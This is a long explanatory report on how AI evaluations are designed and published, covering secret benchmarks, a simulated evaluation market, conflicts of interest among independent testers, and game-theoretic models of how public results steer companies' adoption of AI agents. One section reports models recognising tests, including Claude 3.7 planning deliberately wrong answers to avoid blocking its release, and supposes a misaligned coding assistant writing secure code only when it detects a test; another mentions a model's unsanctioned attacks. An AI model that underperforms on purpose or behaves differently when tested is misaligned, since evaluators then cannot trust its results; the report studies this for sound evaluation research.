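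One proposal is to draw the tasks at random and keep them secret until the developer has trained its model. Because the developer can't be sure which tasks the evaluator knows about, it also prepares for any tasks the evaluator has never heard of. If its guesses about what might be on the test match what matters to society, it trains the best possible model. If they don't, and scores run from 0 to 1, society loses at most four times the share of weight that the developer puts on the wrong tasks. Misplacing 5% of the weight loses society at most 0.2, but at 25% the limit is 1, which is the largest loss possible and so provides no guarantee.

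Secrecy wears off as developers see which tasks come up. Truong and colleagues put an upper limit on the loss from this when a developer starts with the right beliefs, knows every task and sees a few more in each round:

loss ≤ 4 × tasks seen / (tasks seen + all tasks)

With 1,000 tasks in all and 20 in each monthly test, the limit rises from 0.08 after one month to 0.77 after a year. An evaluator can slow the rise by using fewer tasks in each test, but this makes the scores noisier. The other remedy is to keep finding new kinds of task.

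New tasks are also needed because models become too good at the old ones. In Esposito and Zhang's model, a task is most useful when its difficulty is close to what the best AI models can do. If all the leading models solve the same 150 of 200 tasks, only the other 50 can show which model is better. Esposito and Zhang note that models passed the human level on SuperGLUE, a language test, within 18 months of its introduction. They expect the cost of replacing old tasks to rise faster and faster, because fewer and fewer experts can write questions that the best models fail.

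### A simulated market for evaluations

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates the AI market, because nobody can rerun the real one with a different testing policy. The simulation has six developers, one evaluator, a regulator, the news media, four types of funder and 51 groups of customers. Each month, the developers divide their budgets between research, safety and product work. The evaluator publishes scores, customers choose models, and funders move money towards high scorers. The published score for each benchmark is the developer's best so far, which imitates how real developers report results.

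In one version of the simulation, language models played the developers, regulator and funders; in the other, these actors followed fixed rules. Each run covered 40 months and ended with 13 benchmarks in use. Every simulated AI model had six skills, such as reasoning, knowledge and safety, and each benchmark weighted them differently. Dave and colleagues compared five secrecy policies, some of which gave the private tests different skill weights from the public ones. A similarity of 1 means the private and public tests use the same weights.

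| Policy | What the evaluator does |
|---|---|
| All public | Publishes every benchmark |
| Mixed | Keeps 8 benchmarks public, 3 partly private and 2 fully private |
| Mostly private | Relies mainly on private tests, with weights close to the public ones (similarity about 0.95) |
| All private | Uses only private tests, with weights further from the public ones (similarity about 0.85) |
| Private with the same weights | Changes how it reports scores but not the weights |

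The main outcome was the gap between a benchmark's score and the satisfaction of the customers whose needs it matches most closely. When all 13 benchmarks went from public to private, the gap shrank on 10 of them in the version with language models and on 9 in the version with fixed rules. In both versions, it widened on tests of instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning, and with language models it did so in all 10 repetitions. This consistent pattern disappeared when the evaluator kept the weights the same.

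The clinical test shows how a private test can make matters worse. It mainly tests knowledge, but developers in the simulation improved their models' reasoning because the benchmarks as a whole rewarded it more. Suppose a model scores 50 for knowledge and 70 for reasoning. If knowledge counts for 65% of the test and reasoning for 35%, the model scores 57. If a private version weights them equally, the same model scores 60, but customers who need medical knowledge are no better off.

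In Truong and colleagues' theory, secrecy works by changing what developers train for, but in Dave and colleagues' simulation, it mostly changed how the evaluator scored the same skills. When the simulated developers followed fixed rules, the new weights alone accounted for 93–96% of the change in the gaps. Language models might have changed their training more, but Dave and colleagues did not measure this separately or tell the models to aim for the private weights.

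The simulation's results also depend on its designers' choices. Dave and colleagues wrote the weights and customer needs themselves and did not check whether any real private benchmark has the property that widens the gap. When they measured satisfaction only among customers who care most about safety, the gap switched between shrinking and widening for 4 of the 13 benchmarks. With a different set of starting benchmarks, the clinical and legal gaps never widened under fixed rules. Dave and colleagues present the results as hypotheses to test on real leaderboards.

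### Models that recognise a test

Secret tasks do not help if the model can tell it is being tested and behaves differently. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the Volkswagen diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and cut pollution while they ran. The paper also describes a biology test in which Claude 3.7 read that a high score would stop its release. The model began to plan wrong answers, then suspected its ethics were being tested and submitted the correct ones.

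One calculation shows what a clean test record would mean for an AI coding assistant. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned, in which case it would write insecure code in 1% of tasks, independently each time. The probability that a misaligned assistant would pass all 1,000 tests is 0.99^1,000, or about 0.00004. After a clean record, the probability that the assistant is misaligned is therefore below 1 in 20,000.

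This changes if a misaligned assistant recognises some of the tests and always writes secure code in those. If it recognises half of them, the chance that it is misaligned after a clean record is about 0.7%. If it recognises nine in ten, the chance is about 27%. If it recognises all of them, the chance is still 50%, and the 1,000 tests give the company no evidence about whether the assistant is safe. The calculation does not show how often real models behave this way. But a company that reads a safety score needs to know how well the model could distinguish the test from ordinary use, which it cannot learn by running more tests of the same kind.

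### What independent testers can fix

An outside tester has less reason than a developer to hide a bad score. NPR reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside testers, but that many people question how independent the field is. Testers may depend on developers for money, access to the models and the freedom to publish.

Gray Swan's tracker opened to the public on 1 December 2026. In its launch announcement, Gray Swan (2026) says that it pays for its public evaluations itself, has full editorial control over the findings and publishes a policy on conflicts of interest. It contrasts these evaluations with the private ones it runs for AI developers. Gray Swan also states on its tracker page that it publishes every result. If so, a missing score means that Gray Swan did not run the test, and readers need not infer a bad result. Many scores are missing, since the site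 has reports on 78 models but its reward hacking test covers only 20 of them.

Gray Swan still has a stake in the results. Its *Latest News* announces a $40 million funding round, lists Anthropic and OpenAI among the company's users, and promotes products that detect prompt injection. Its *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* offers developers private testing and safety training for their models. The company could gain from treating its customers gently, and from making models look vulnerable to attacks that its products detect.

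According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, OpenAI and Anthropic took the top seven places for reward hacking. They may have better models. Nvidia helped develop 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks, and its model still did worst on prompt injection. This counts against favouritism, although the prompt injection benchmark was not one of those 12. Outsiders cannot check for favouritism by running the same tests, because Gray Swan keeps the tasks private so that they stay out of training data. This also prevents other people from finding faulty tasks like the ones OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified.

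Developers may also know this kind of test well even if they have never seen the tasks. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who include staff of Gray Swan, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, reported on a public prompt injection competition. Gray Swan says that its prompt injection benchmark draws on research with developers. A developer that took part has probably had more chance to train against similar attacks. If its model scores better, the model might be better protected against prompt injection in general, or only against the kinds of attack that Gray Swan uses.

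The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of testing organisations, has published minimum conditions for independent work, which cover access, payment and when testers should step aside. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that these conditions leave large gaps. Bak-Coleman writes that they do not cover pending job offers and cannot stop a tester from worrying that it will lose access next time if its report is harsh. He also objects that donors to testing organisations can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026), published in *Just Security*, asks whether Anthropic's approach to outside evaluations will lead to meaningful oversight.

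Bak-Coleman's example of a tester and a developer is invented, so it shows how pressure could change a report but not how often it does. Testers with privileged access sometimes publish unwelcome results, as AISI did when it reported GPT-6 Astra's unsanctioned attacks. But AISI is a government body and does not need developers' money. A small non-profit, or a company with developers among its customers, may find it harder to publish such results.

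Rivals can also test each other's models. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's released models and published the results. A rival has a reason to be harsh, so its praise is more credible. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* reports that Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 better aligned than its own models. But an independent rival can still choose an unsuitable test setup. Anthropic admitted that its setup might have put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage, especially in tasks with external tools.

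A second tester with different methods and funding can help expose such errors. Concordia AI runs another public tracker, which follows models from 15 developers and covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, and loss of control, according to *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*. If Concordia AI and Gray Swan agree about a model, their finding is probably not due entirely to either one's harness or customers. But they could still make the same mistake if the model recognises both sets of tests.

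## Is a precise result always better than a noisy one?

Evaluation results might do harm even if the evaluator publishes all of them and makes only random errors, because companies that want to match one another overreact to those errors. More precise results reduce this problem, but a precise public result sometimes makes a group's behaviour harder to predict.

### When a noisy result is worse than silence

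In the invoice example, a company that follows Morris and Shin's model gives the published figure a weight of p/(p + q(1 − r)), where p and q are the precisions of the published figure and its own trial, and r is the weight on matching the others. The company's choice misses the truth by the weighted sum of the two errors, which have variances of 1/p and 1/q. The average squared miss, which Morris and Shin use as the group's loss, is therefore:

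loss = (p + q(1 − r)²) / (p + q(1 − r))²

The loss counts only the distance from the truth, because Morris and Shin treat matching other companies as a contest in which one company gains only what another loses. This would be the case if auditors always questioned the ten companies furthest from common practice, since a company could then escape an audit only if another took its place.

Suppose r is 0.75 and each company tests the agent on 250 invoices. If we count 25 tasks as a precision of 1, q is 10. If the agent's true success rate is about 50%, its score on a 25-task test has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The table shows what happens when an evaluator publishes results from tests of different sizes.

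| Tasks in the published test | p | Weight on the published figure | Loss | Typical error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No published test | 0 | 0 | 0.100 | 3.2 |
| 25 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.133 | 3.6 |
| 125 | 5 | 0.67 | 0.100 | 3.2 |
| 250 | 10 | 0.80 | 0.068 | 2.6 |

A company that cared only about the truth would give the 25-task test a weight of 0.09. The matching motive raises that weight to 0.29, which leaves the group worse off than if the evaluator had published nothing. With the 125-task test, the group is no better or worse off than with no published result, and with the 250-task test it is clearly better off.

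In general, a little more public precision raises the loss only if r is above 0.5 and

q/p > 1 / ((2r − 1)(1 − r))

At r = 0.75, the right-hand side is 8, so the loss rises until the published test has about 31 tasks and falls after that. It returns to its starting level at p = q(2r − 1). An evaluator that cannot reach that precision should publish nothing, and one that can should make its test as precise as possible. The better informed the companies already are, the more precise the published test must be to reduce the loss below its starting level. If they have no evidence of their own, the loss is 1/p and any published result helps. More precise private trials always reduce the loss in this model.

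Statistical agencies face the same choice between early, noisy figures and later, better ones. Morris and Shin report that Australia moved from monthly to quarterly trade figures because noise in the monthly ones made financial markets too volatile.

### How often the harmful case occurs

In *Morris and Shin (2002) Is Actually Pro Transparency, Not Con*, Lars Svensson (2006) replied that (2r − 1)(1 − r) is at most 1/8, at r = 0.75. A small increase in public precision can therefore do harm only if the public signal is less than one eighth as precise as each private one. At r = 0.625 or r = 0.875, it would have to be less than about one eleventh as precise. Svensson thought this very unlikely for a central bank, which spends far more on economic data than any private firm. He also noted that a public signal as precise as a private one is always better than silence, and that complete silence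 is unrealistic because some public information always exists.

AI evaluators may have a similar advantage on some questions. Few companies could build a simulated network like AISI's Zero Energy to test how well a model attacks it. On routine work, though, a company may know more than the evaluator. A firm that has tried an agent on 250 of its own invoices has results from ten times as many tasks as a 25-task benchmark provides. Publishing the benchmark result would then be worse than publishing nothing whenever r is above 0.55.

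In their published reply, Morris, Shin and Tong (2006) accepted Svensson's conclusions but noted that when r is close to 1, a public signal may need to be almost as precise as a private one to be better than no public signal. At r = 0.95, for example, it needs 90% of the private signal's precision. They concluded that the question is now empirical and that the answer depends on the context.

They also gave an example in which the public and private signals share an error. Two people each have a private estimate, and the same mistaken belief affects both estimates and one of the central bank's two sources. In one natural case, the mistaken belief affects the bank's source as much as ordinary noise does. If the bank then combines its sources in the best way, its public figure has at most half the error variance. But with r = 0.5, the loss is 0.389 if the bank publishes the combined figure and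 0.347 if it publishes only the unaffected source. Svensson preferred to assume that the mistaken belief affects the bank's source half as much, which makes the combined figure better, with a loss of 0.2.

If companies and evaluators all ran an agent in the same flawed harness, they would share this kind of error. A noisier score from a different harness might then help them more than a precise score from the usual one.

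James and Lawler (2007) changed the model so that the central bank also acts on the economy directly, and found that disclosing its information is always undesirable. An evaluator that only tests AI and publishes the results has no such power, so their result is more relevant to a government that also regulates AI or buys it on a large scale.

### When following the others helps or hurts them

Companies that build on the same new agent can help one another, because their purchases fund tools they all use. *Transparency of Information and Coordination in Economies with Investment Complementarities* (Angeletos and Pavan, 2004) studies a game of this kind. Each company's return on investment depends partly on the true state of the economy and partly on average investment. Each company ignores how its own investment benefits the others, so companies coordinate less than would be best for the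 group. In this game, more precise public information always raises total profit.

With the symbols used above, the loss in the investment game is proportional to:

((1 − 2r)p + q(1 − r)²) / (p + q(1 − r))²

The factor 1 − 2r reduces the loss from shared errors, because companies that make the same mistake still act alike. With r = 0.4 and q = 10, publishing a result with a precision of 1 cuts the loss from 0.100 to 0.078. Under Morris and Shin's formula, the loss falls only to 0.094. Angeletos and Pavan assume that r is below 0.5, and at those values public precision does no harm in Morris and Shin's contest either, so the comparison does not show a change from harm to benefit.

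In the investment game, more precise private trials can reduce total profit because they lead companies to decide differently from one another. At r = 0.4, this happens once the public result is more than 1.8 times as precise as a private trial. Hellwig found that more precise private information may also do harm when firms set prices under monopolistic competition, whereas public announcements always help by bringing prices closer together.

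Suppose several competing companies sell the same AI bookkeeping service, and each must decide how much capacity to build. When the others build more, the price falls, so a company does best to build less. Angeletos and Pavan (2007) found that more precise public information can reduce the companies' total profit if this reaction is strong enough that each cuts more than one unit of capacity for every unit the others add on average.

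For example, suppose each company cuts its output by three units for every unit it expects the others to add on average. Demand has a variance of 1, and each company has a private forecast with a precision of 1. Profits are scaled so that the expected profit from adjusting to demand is 1 when everyone knows demand exactly. This profit is 1.28 with private forecasts alone and falls to 1.17 if someone also publishes a forecast with a precision of 1. Private forecasts differ, so companies that expect high demand expand while others hold back, which keeps the price higher. After a public forecast, they expand together and the price falls. These figures exclude customers, who may gain from lower prices. If the companies competed by setting prices instead of quantities, more precise public information would always raise their profits.

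Angeletos and Pavan also considered information about profits that companies make partly at one another's expense. If others lose more than half of what a company gains, better information about these profits reduces the group's total payoff, even if the information is private. An evaluation of how well a model can win customers from rivals might be an example, but an evaluation of how much working time the model saves probably would not.

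### When a precise result allows two outcomes

For a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to build on an agent, high precision brings a risk of its own. In the threshold model, the published result z and the relative cost c determine t*, the readiness above which adoption succeeds:

√q N(t*) − p t* = √(p + q) N(c) − p z

N is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The right-hand side is a fixed number once the evaluator has published z. On the left, √q N(t*) rises with t*, while −p t* falls. N rises most slowly at t* = 0.5, where its slope is √(2π), or about 2.51. If √q times this slope is at least p, the left-hand side never falls, so it can equal the right-hand side only once. Every published result therefore leads to a single threshold if:

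p ≤ √(2πq)

Kuhle derives the equivalent condition for a currency attack and credits the original version to Morris and Shin. With q = 4, the limit is about 5.01. Suppose p is 6, c is 0.5 and the published result is 0.5. The equation then simplifies to:

N(t*) = 3(t* − 0.5)

This has three solutions, at about 0.14, 0.50 and 0.86. If the companies expect the threshold to be 0.14, each adopts unless its own trial result is below −0.40. If they expect 0.86, each adopts only if its trial result is above 1.40. For an agent with a true readiness of 0.5, about 96 of the 100 companies adopt in the first case and about 4 in the second. The evidence is the same in both cases, and each expectation proves correct. The solution at 0.50 is unstable, since a small change in expectations would move the companies towards one of the other two.

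If the published result is 0.6, the equation becomes N(t*) = 3(t* − 0.6), which has one solution, at about t* = 0.05. Beyond this point, the left side of the equation stays above the right side. They are closest at about t* = 0.73, where the left side is 0.60 and the right side is 0.38. A good enough published result therefore removes the bad outcome. With these precisions, several thresholds are possible only when the published result is between about 0.474 and 0.526.

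Just outside this range, small differences in the result still change the threshold a lot. A result of 0.47 gives a threshold of about 0.90, and a result of 0.53 gives about 0.10. If p were 1 instead of 6, the same difference would move the threshold by only about 0.015.

The published result doesn't have to be very precise for this to happen. With a precision of 6, its estimate of the number of adopters needed is typically off by about 41 out of 100. If each company's own trial were accurate to within about 10 adopters, q would be 100 and the limit on p would be about 25. Several outcomes would then become possible once the published result was accurate to within about 20 adopters, which is only a quarter as precise as a trial. This condition is much easier to meet than the one in Svensson's dispute with Morris and Shin.

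Open disagreement can restore a single outcome. In Kuhle's model, people start with different beliefs, and everyone knows how these beliefs are spread. Companies would be in the same position if they corrected a published score by different amounts, perhaps because they disagreed about how far to trust the developer. With q = 4 and p = 6, a standard deviation of about 0.22 in their corrected scores would be enough to restore a single outcome. Above about 0.40, there is only one outcome regardless of how precise the signals are.

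Whether having two possible outcomes is a problem depends on which one the group reaches. Angeletos and Pavan's 2004 paper also examined a game in which investment pays a bonus if enough people invest. If people settle on the better outcome, perfectly precise public information is best. If they settle on the worse one, the paper's simulations suggest that public information is best when it is as precise as possible without allowing a second outcome. The laboratory groups that Heinemann and colleagues studied leaned towards the better outcome, which is some reason for optimism, although the participants risked much less than a company would.

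### When companies test less for themselves

The analysis so far assumes that each company runs the same trial whatever the evaluator publishes. But a company that can read a good result for free has less reason to pay for its own, an effect economists call crowding out. *Optimal and Robust Disclosure of Public Information* (Ui, 2022) models participants who choose the precision of their private signals and pay more for higher precision. If each extra unit of precision costs the same, each participant gives up 1/(1 − r) units of its own precision for every unit added to the public signal, or four units when r = 0.75.

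Suppose each company would test 250 invoices if the evaluator published nothing. If the evaluator publishes a 25-task test, each company tests only 150. The typical error in their decisions then rises from 3.2 to 4.7 percentage points, whereas it would have risen only to 3.6 if they had kept testing 250. If the published test has about 63 tasks, the companies stop testing, and the typical error reaches 6.3 points. The published test would need 250 tasks to bring the error back to 3.2, twice as many as when the companies' own trials stayed the same size.

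The companies are still better off by their own accounts. When each invoice costs the same to test, they save more on trials than they lose from the larger errors. But if an agent pays a supplier the wrong amount, the supplier bears part of the cost and gets none of the savings. The model includes only the companies' payoffs and testing costs, so disclosure can score better in it even when outsiders lose.

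The effect is weaker when testing becomes more expensive as companies do more of it. Ui measures this with the elasticity of marginal cost, which is the percentage by which the cost of one more unit of precision rises when precision rises by 1%. The welfare effect of public precision has the same sign as when costs are constant if the elasticity is close to zero, and the same sign as when private trials are fixed if it is high enough. In Morris and Shin's contest, more public precision always helps when costs are constant but can do harm when they rise.

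An evaluator may not know what testing costs the companies, so Ui also looks for the policy that does best under the least favourable cost function. In both Morris and Shin's contest and quantity competition in a crowded market, that policy is to publish results as precisely as possible.

Companies can choose what to investigate as well as how much. *Impacts of Public Information on Flexible Information Acquisition* (Ui, 2022) models participants who can acquire any kind of private signal, at a cost proportional to the uncertainty it removes. If participants don't care what the others do, private information falls by exactly as much as public information rises, so each participant knows as much as before. If they want to match one another, private information falls by more, and each ends up knowing less. The table compares how more precise public information affects the group's total payoff,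 after testing costs, in each case.

| Type of decision | Private evidence is fixed | Companies choose the precision of a trial | Companies also choose what to investigate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest to match the others | Can fall if r is above 0.5 | Can fall if costs rise, but only at a higher r | Can fall at a lower r |
| Investment that helps the others | Always rises | Always rises | Can fall if the others' choices matter enough |
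| Quantity competition | Can fall if crowding is strong | Can fall if crowding is strong | Always rises |

When companies can choose what to investigate, the results for investment and quantity competition are reversed, so an evaluator cannot tell which policy is best from the type of decision alone. In this version of the model, publishing nothing is never the best policy, because companies with very little public information spend too much on gathering their own. A perfectly precise result is best even in the investment game, where a partial improvement in precision can do harm.

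### What researchers would need to measure

Researchers could estimate r for AI deployers by giving randomly chosen companies the same evaluation of an agent, along with different but accurate figures on its use in various industries. If companies that see higher figures hand over more work to the agent, they probably want to match the others. If they hand over less, crowding is the more likely explanation. But companies may also treat wide use as a sign of quality, so researchers would need to ask companies how good they think the agent is and compare those that gave similar answers.

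An investor's r probably depends on how long they plan to hold a share. A trader who will sell next month needs to guess what others will pay, while a fund that will hold for ten years depends more on the developer's profits. Morris and Shin cite Paul Krugman's 2001 suggestion that companies were starting to make the same kind of hair-trigger investment decisions as financial investors. This would mean a higher r for companies too, but Krugman was describing the American economy at the time and gave no figure to use for AI.

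To compare p and q, researchers would need published scores, private trial results and the success rates that companies later achieve in ordinary use. With data on enough models, they could estimate how large each type of error is and whether published tests and private trials tend to be wrong in the same direction. They would need separate estimates for different uses, because a published cybersecurity test might be far more precise than anything a small company could run, while a general benchmark might be a poor predictor of how well a model handles that company's invoices.

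To use the threshold model, researchers would have to convert errors in an agent's benchmark score into errors in the number of adopters needed to attract insurers and toolmakers. The score doesn't show whether that number is 30 companies or 60. Without that conversion, researchers can't tell whether one outcome is possible or two, even if they have an exact estimate of the score's error.

Profit data could help show whether one company's adoption of an agent benefits or harms others. Researchers could follow companies whose own use of an agent stayed the same while use elsewhere grew for unrelated reasons, such as a regional subsidy. Rising profits would point towards the investment game and falling profits towards crowding. To measure crowding out, researchers would need companies' testing budgets before and after an evaluator published a relevant result, and the cost of each additional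 test. Smaller budgets alone would not show harm, since the companies might be saving money on tests they no longer need.

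## How many disclosures does it take to change what a group does?

There is no fixed number, and no study seems to have measured a typical one for AI. In the threshold model, the number depends on how many companies must join, what joining costs and how much each result adds to the earlier ones. One good result can be enough for an AI agent that needs 52 of 100 companies to adopt it, while an agent that needs 70 may need four good results. It also matters who knows about the results, when they appear and whether people still take them seriously.

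### Why later results can do more than the first

If several published results are equally precise and their errors are independent, the average of n results is n times as precise as one of them. Companies can therefore treat five results, each with a precision of 1, as a single result with a precision of 5.

As before, each company's private trial has a precision of 4, and building on the agent costs half of what success pays, or $5 million out of $10 million. If the published results average 0.6, the threshold equation simplifies to:

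2N(t*) = n(t* − 0.6)

The table gives the solutions and, for comparison, the threshold when each company receives the same results in a sealed letter and believes no other company has received them. The last column is the publicity multiplier.

| Number of results | Threshold t* | Most adopters the agent can need and still succeed | Threshold with sealed letters | Publicity multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
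| 0 | 0.500 | 50 | 0.500 | – |
| 1 | 0.475 | 52 | 0.489 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 0.434 | 56 | 0.478 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 0.359 | 64 | 0.467 | 4.3 |
| 4 | 0.229 | 77 | 0.456 | 6.4 |
| 5 | 0.111 | 88 | 0.445 | 8.0 |

With sealed letters, each result lowers the threshold by about 0.011. With published results, the first lowers it by 0.025 and the fourth by 0.130, about five times as much. The fourth result provides no more information about the agent than the first did, but it makes the other companies easier to predict. A company with a disappointing trial has to worry that the others were disappointed too when there is little published evidence, but once there is a lot, it knows that the others are relying mostly on the same good average.

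At first, n results lower the threshold by a total of roughly 0.1n/(5.01 − n), so each new result lowers it by more than the last. This effect eventually weakens because the threshold cannot fall below 0, and the fifth result lowers it slightly less than the fourth. A sixth result raises the combined precision above about 5.01, beyond which more than one outcome is possible. *Public Information Precision and Coordination Failure* (Banerjee and Maier, 2016) describes the same tension, in which more precise disclosure reduces uncertainty about the facts but can increase uncertainty about what other people will do.

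The cost of building can matter more than the number of published results. An agent that needs 60 adopters succeeds without any published results if building costs $4 million. At $5 million, it needs three results averaging 0.6. At $6 million, results with that average make success harder, and five of them raise the threshold from 0.60 to 0.83. A company that could lose $6 million or gain $4 million builds only if it thinks the chance of success is above 60%. Results averaging 0.6 suggest a borderline agent, so the more of them everyone has seen, the more each company expects the others to stay out.

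Real results would not keep averaging 0.6, and several noisy ones can move a group a long way in the wrong direction. With a precision of 1, the error in each result has a standard deviation of 1, which is as wide as the whole range in which the companies' choices matter. An agent that needs 40 adopters has a true readiness of 0.6. If nobody publishes anything, the threshold is 0.5 and this agent always succeeds. With one published result, it succeeds about 69% of the time, and with five, about 59%.

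### Results that share the same mistakes

Different testers often use the same public tasks, the same harness or the same AI model to grade answers. A fault in any of these affects all their results, so the errors are correlated. Let s be the correlation between the errors of any two results. If each result has a precision of 1, the variance of their average is (1 + (n − 1)s)/n. The number of independent results they are worth is therefore:

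n / (1 + (n − 1)s)

If s is 0.3, five results are worth about 2.3 independent ones and ten are worth about 2.7. However many there are, they are never worth more than 1/0.3, or about 3.3. Five such results lower the threshold to 0.42, compared with 0.11 if they were independent, and an unlimited number would lower it only to 0.32. An agent that needs 70 adopters would therefore never succeed with any number of these results, although four independent ones would be enough.

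A test with new methods is worth much more than another of the same kind. Suppose evaluators have already published four results whose errors have a correlation of 0.3, which together are worth about 2.1 independent results. A fifth result with the same correlation adds less than 0.2 and lowers the threshold to 0.42, while one with independent errors adds 1 and lowers it to 0.35.

Readers may not notice the overlap, because a shared fault also makes results agree. Companies that treat the five correlated results as independent will estimate the standard deviation of the average error at 0.45, when it is 0.66. They will all be too confident, and they will err in the same direction. Reuel and colleagues found that most scores come from only one party, so readers rarely have this problem yet.

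### Why private messages cannot replace an announcement

Companies could tell one another privately that the agent works, rather than wait for a published result. *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) showed that this can fail to change what they do, however many messages they exchange.

Suppose companies A and B must each decide whether to build. If the agent is ready and both build, each gains $5 million. Otherwise, a company that builds loses $5 million. Only A learns whether the agent is ready. If it is, A's computer automatically sends B a message, B's computer confirms receipt, A's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1% chance of getting lost, and the exchange stops when one does. The agent has a 49% chance of being ready, as in the worked example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof*.

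1. If B receives nothing, either the agent is not ready, which has a probability of 51%, or A's message failed to arrive, which has a probability of 0.49%. B stays out.
2. If A has sent a message and heard nothing back, either the message failed to arrive or B's confirmation did. The first is slightly more likely, at 50.25%, because B can only send a confirmation if the message arrives. In that case B stays out. Even if B would build in the other case, A loses about $25,000 on average by building, so A stays out.
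3. If B has sent one confirmation and heard nothing more, either the confirmation failed to arrive, so A stays out, or A's reply did. The odds are the same as in step 2, so B stays out.

The same reasoning applies after ten messages or a thousand. Both companies know that the agent is ready, and each knows that the other knows, but neither builds. If someone announced the news to both at once, they could both build. *Faulty Communication* extends the result to larger groups whose members meet publicly but never all together, as could happen in a series of industry workshops.

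Real companies may be less cautious. The participants in Cornand and Heinemann's experiment reasoned about others for only a few steps, and a company that stops after three steps has no reason to worry once it has received ten messages.

*Approximating Common Knowledge with Common Beliefs* (Dov Monderer and Dov Samet, 1989) proposes a weaker requirement than common knowledge. A fact is common p-belief if everyone thinks it has a probability of at least p, everyone thinks there is a probability of at least p that everyone thinks so, and so on. Here p is a probability, not a precision. In the example, the two companies can build together if the agent's readiness is common p-belief, with p at least as high as the chance of success they need to break even.

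However many messages A and B exchange, the agent's readiness is common p-belief only for values of p up to about 0.4975. If building costs $5 million and success pays $10 million, each company needs a 50% chance of success, so 0.4975 is slightly too low. If building cost $4 million instead, a 40% chance would be enough, and both could build after the first message.

An announcement does better even if it sometimes goes unread. If each of two companies independently has a 95% chance of seeing it, a company that has seen it believes there is a 95% chance that the other has too. The agent's readiness is then common p-belief at 0.95 among companies that have seen the announcement. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) similarly finds that two players can coordinate if a mediator informs both in the same way and messages rarely fail.

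With 100 companies, a small difference in readership can decide whether they build. Suppose a published result shows that the agent is ready, but success requires 60 companies to build, and only those that have read the result will consider it. If each company has a 60% chance of reading the result, one that has read it will estimate about a 57% chance that enough others have too. If each has a 55% chance, that estimate falls to about 21%. When building costs half of what success pays, companies that have read the result will build at 60% readership but not at 55%. Once a result is convincing, getting more companies to read it may help more than publishing another.

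A group can also collect private reports and publish them together. *Conditional Disclosure as a Coordination Device* (Cashman, 2026) studies a contract for people who hold a controversial view and fear retaliation. An administrator keeps their signatures secret until enough people have signed, then publishes all the names. Companies whose trials of an agent went badly could do the same if each was afraid to criticise a supplier alone. Whoever writes the contract chooses how many signatures are required, and the number should be high enough to protect the signers.

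In one of Cashman's examples, a state variable measures how favourable conditions are for speaking out. People join the contract once the variable reaches 0.618, compared with 0.643 for speaking openly. The lower threshold depends on signing having little downside, and on a core of people who would join anyway. Signers must also trust the administrator not to leak their names.

### Regular reports that prevent a panic

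A group can also break up after it has formed. Suppose all 100 companies have built on the agent and depend on one small firm for its tools. The firm can survive losing some customers, but nobody knows how many. Contracts come up for renewal one after another, and no company can see who has already left. Companies may abandon a sound firm only because each fears that the others are leaving.

Basak and Zhou (2020) modeled this kind of problem in *Diffusing Coordination Risk*. In the model, a public test at regular intervals reports only whether the firm would survive if nobody else left. They proved that if the tests are frequent enough, no company leaves a firm that has passed the latest one, whatever the company's private evidence. The proof assumes that companies follow cutoff rules, leaving only if their private evidence is bad enough.

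The argument works backward from the last test, after which only a few companies have yet to decide whether to stay. Even if they all left, the firm would fail only if it had barely passed that test. Each of them therefore thinks the firm will probably survive, and stays. The companies in the group before them know this, so they need to worry only about one another. They are also few, so they stay too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier group, back to the first.

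In one of Basak and Zhou's examples, a company stays with a firm only if it thinks the firm has more than a 70% chance of surviving. Its private estimate of the share of customers the firm can lose is off by up to 50 percentage points. Without tests, the firm survives only if it can lose at least 70% of its customers. With two tests, there are five possible outcomes. In the best, every firm that could survive does, and in the worst, a firm must still be able to lose 66% of its customers to survive. Under the same assumptions, their condition for ruling out every bad outcome requires at least five tests.

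The number of tests needed rises quickly as companies become harder to reassure. Two would be enough if companies stayed whenever they put the chance of survival above 50%, but it would take 18 if they needed 90%. More precise private evidence also raises the number, because companies are then less willing to ignore it. If private estimates were four times as precise in the 70% example, the firm would need nine tests.

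Publishing more detail could make the firm less safe. If everyone knew exactly how many customers the firm could lose and how many had left, a panic would still be possible whenever the firm could not survive losing all its customers.

In the model, the firm chooses its testing schedule before it knows its own strength. It doesn't need to commit to honest reports, because a firm that fails a test will collapse anyway and gains nothing by hiding the failure. But Basak and Zhou note that customers must believe the tests will continue, so the firm may need to commit to continuing them if testing is expensive. An AI evaluator that might lose its funding after two tests could not offer the same reassurance.

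Borrowers can get a similar effect by spreading out their debt repayment dates, since every payment shows lenders that they are still solvent. Basak and Zhou cite a 2018 study by Choi, Hackbarth and Zechner, which found that companies at high risk of being unable to renew their debts spread their repayment dates more. This suggests that borrowers value the practice, but it does not show that the news from each payment prevents panics.

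### One warning at the right time

In the model with regular tests, the renewal date determines when each company decides. If companies can leave whenever they like, one announcement may be enough. Basak and Zhou (2025) explain this in *Panics and Early Warnings* with an example that we can apply to two of the toolmaker's customers. The toolmaker may be safe, doomed or fragile, where a fragile toolmaker fails if either customer leaves. A customer that leaves at once gets a payoff of 1. A customer that stays to the end gets 2 if the toolmaker survives and 0 if it fails.

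Customers can also wait for an alert, which the announcer sends only if the firm can no longer be saved. A customer that waits and leaves after an alert gets 1 − c, where c is the loss from the delay. A customer that plans to leave whether or not there is an alert would do better to leave at once. So any customer that waits will stay if there is no alert, and the firm will survive.

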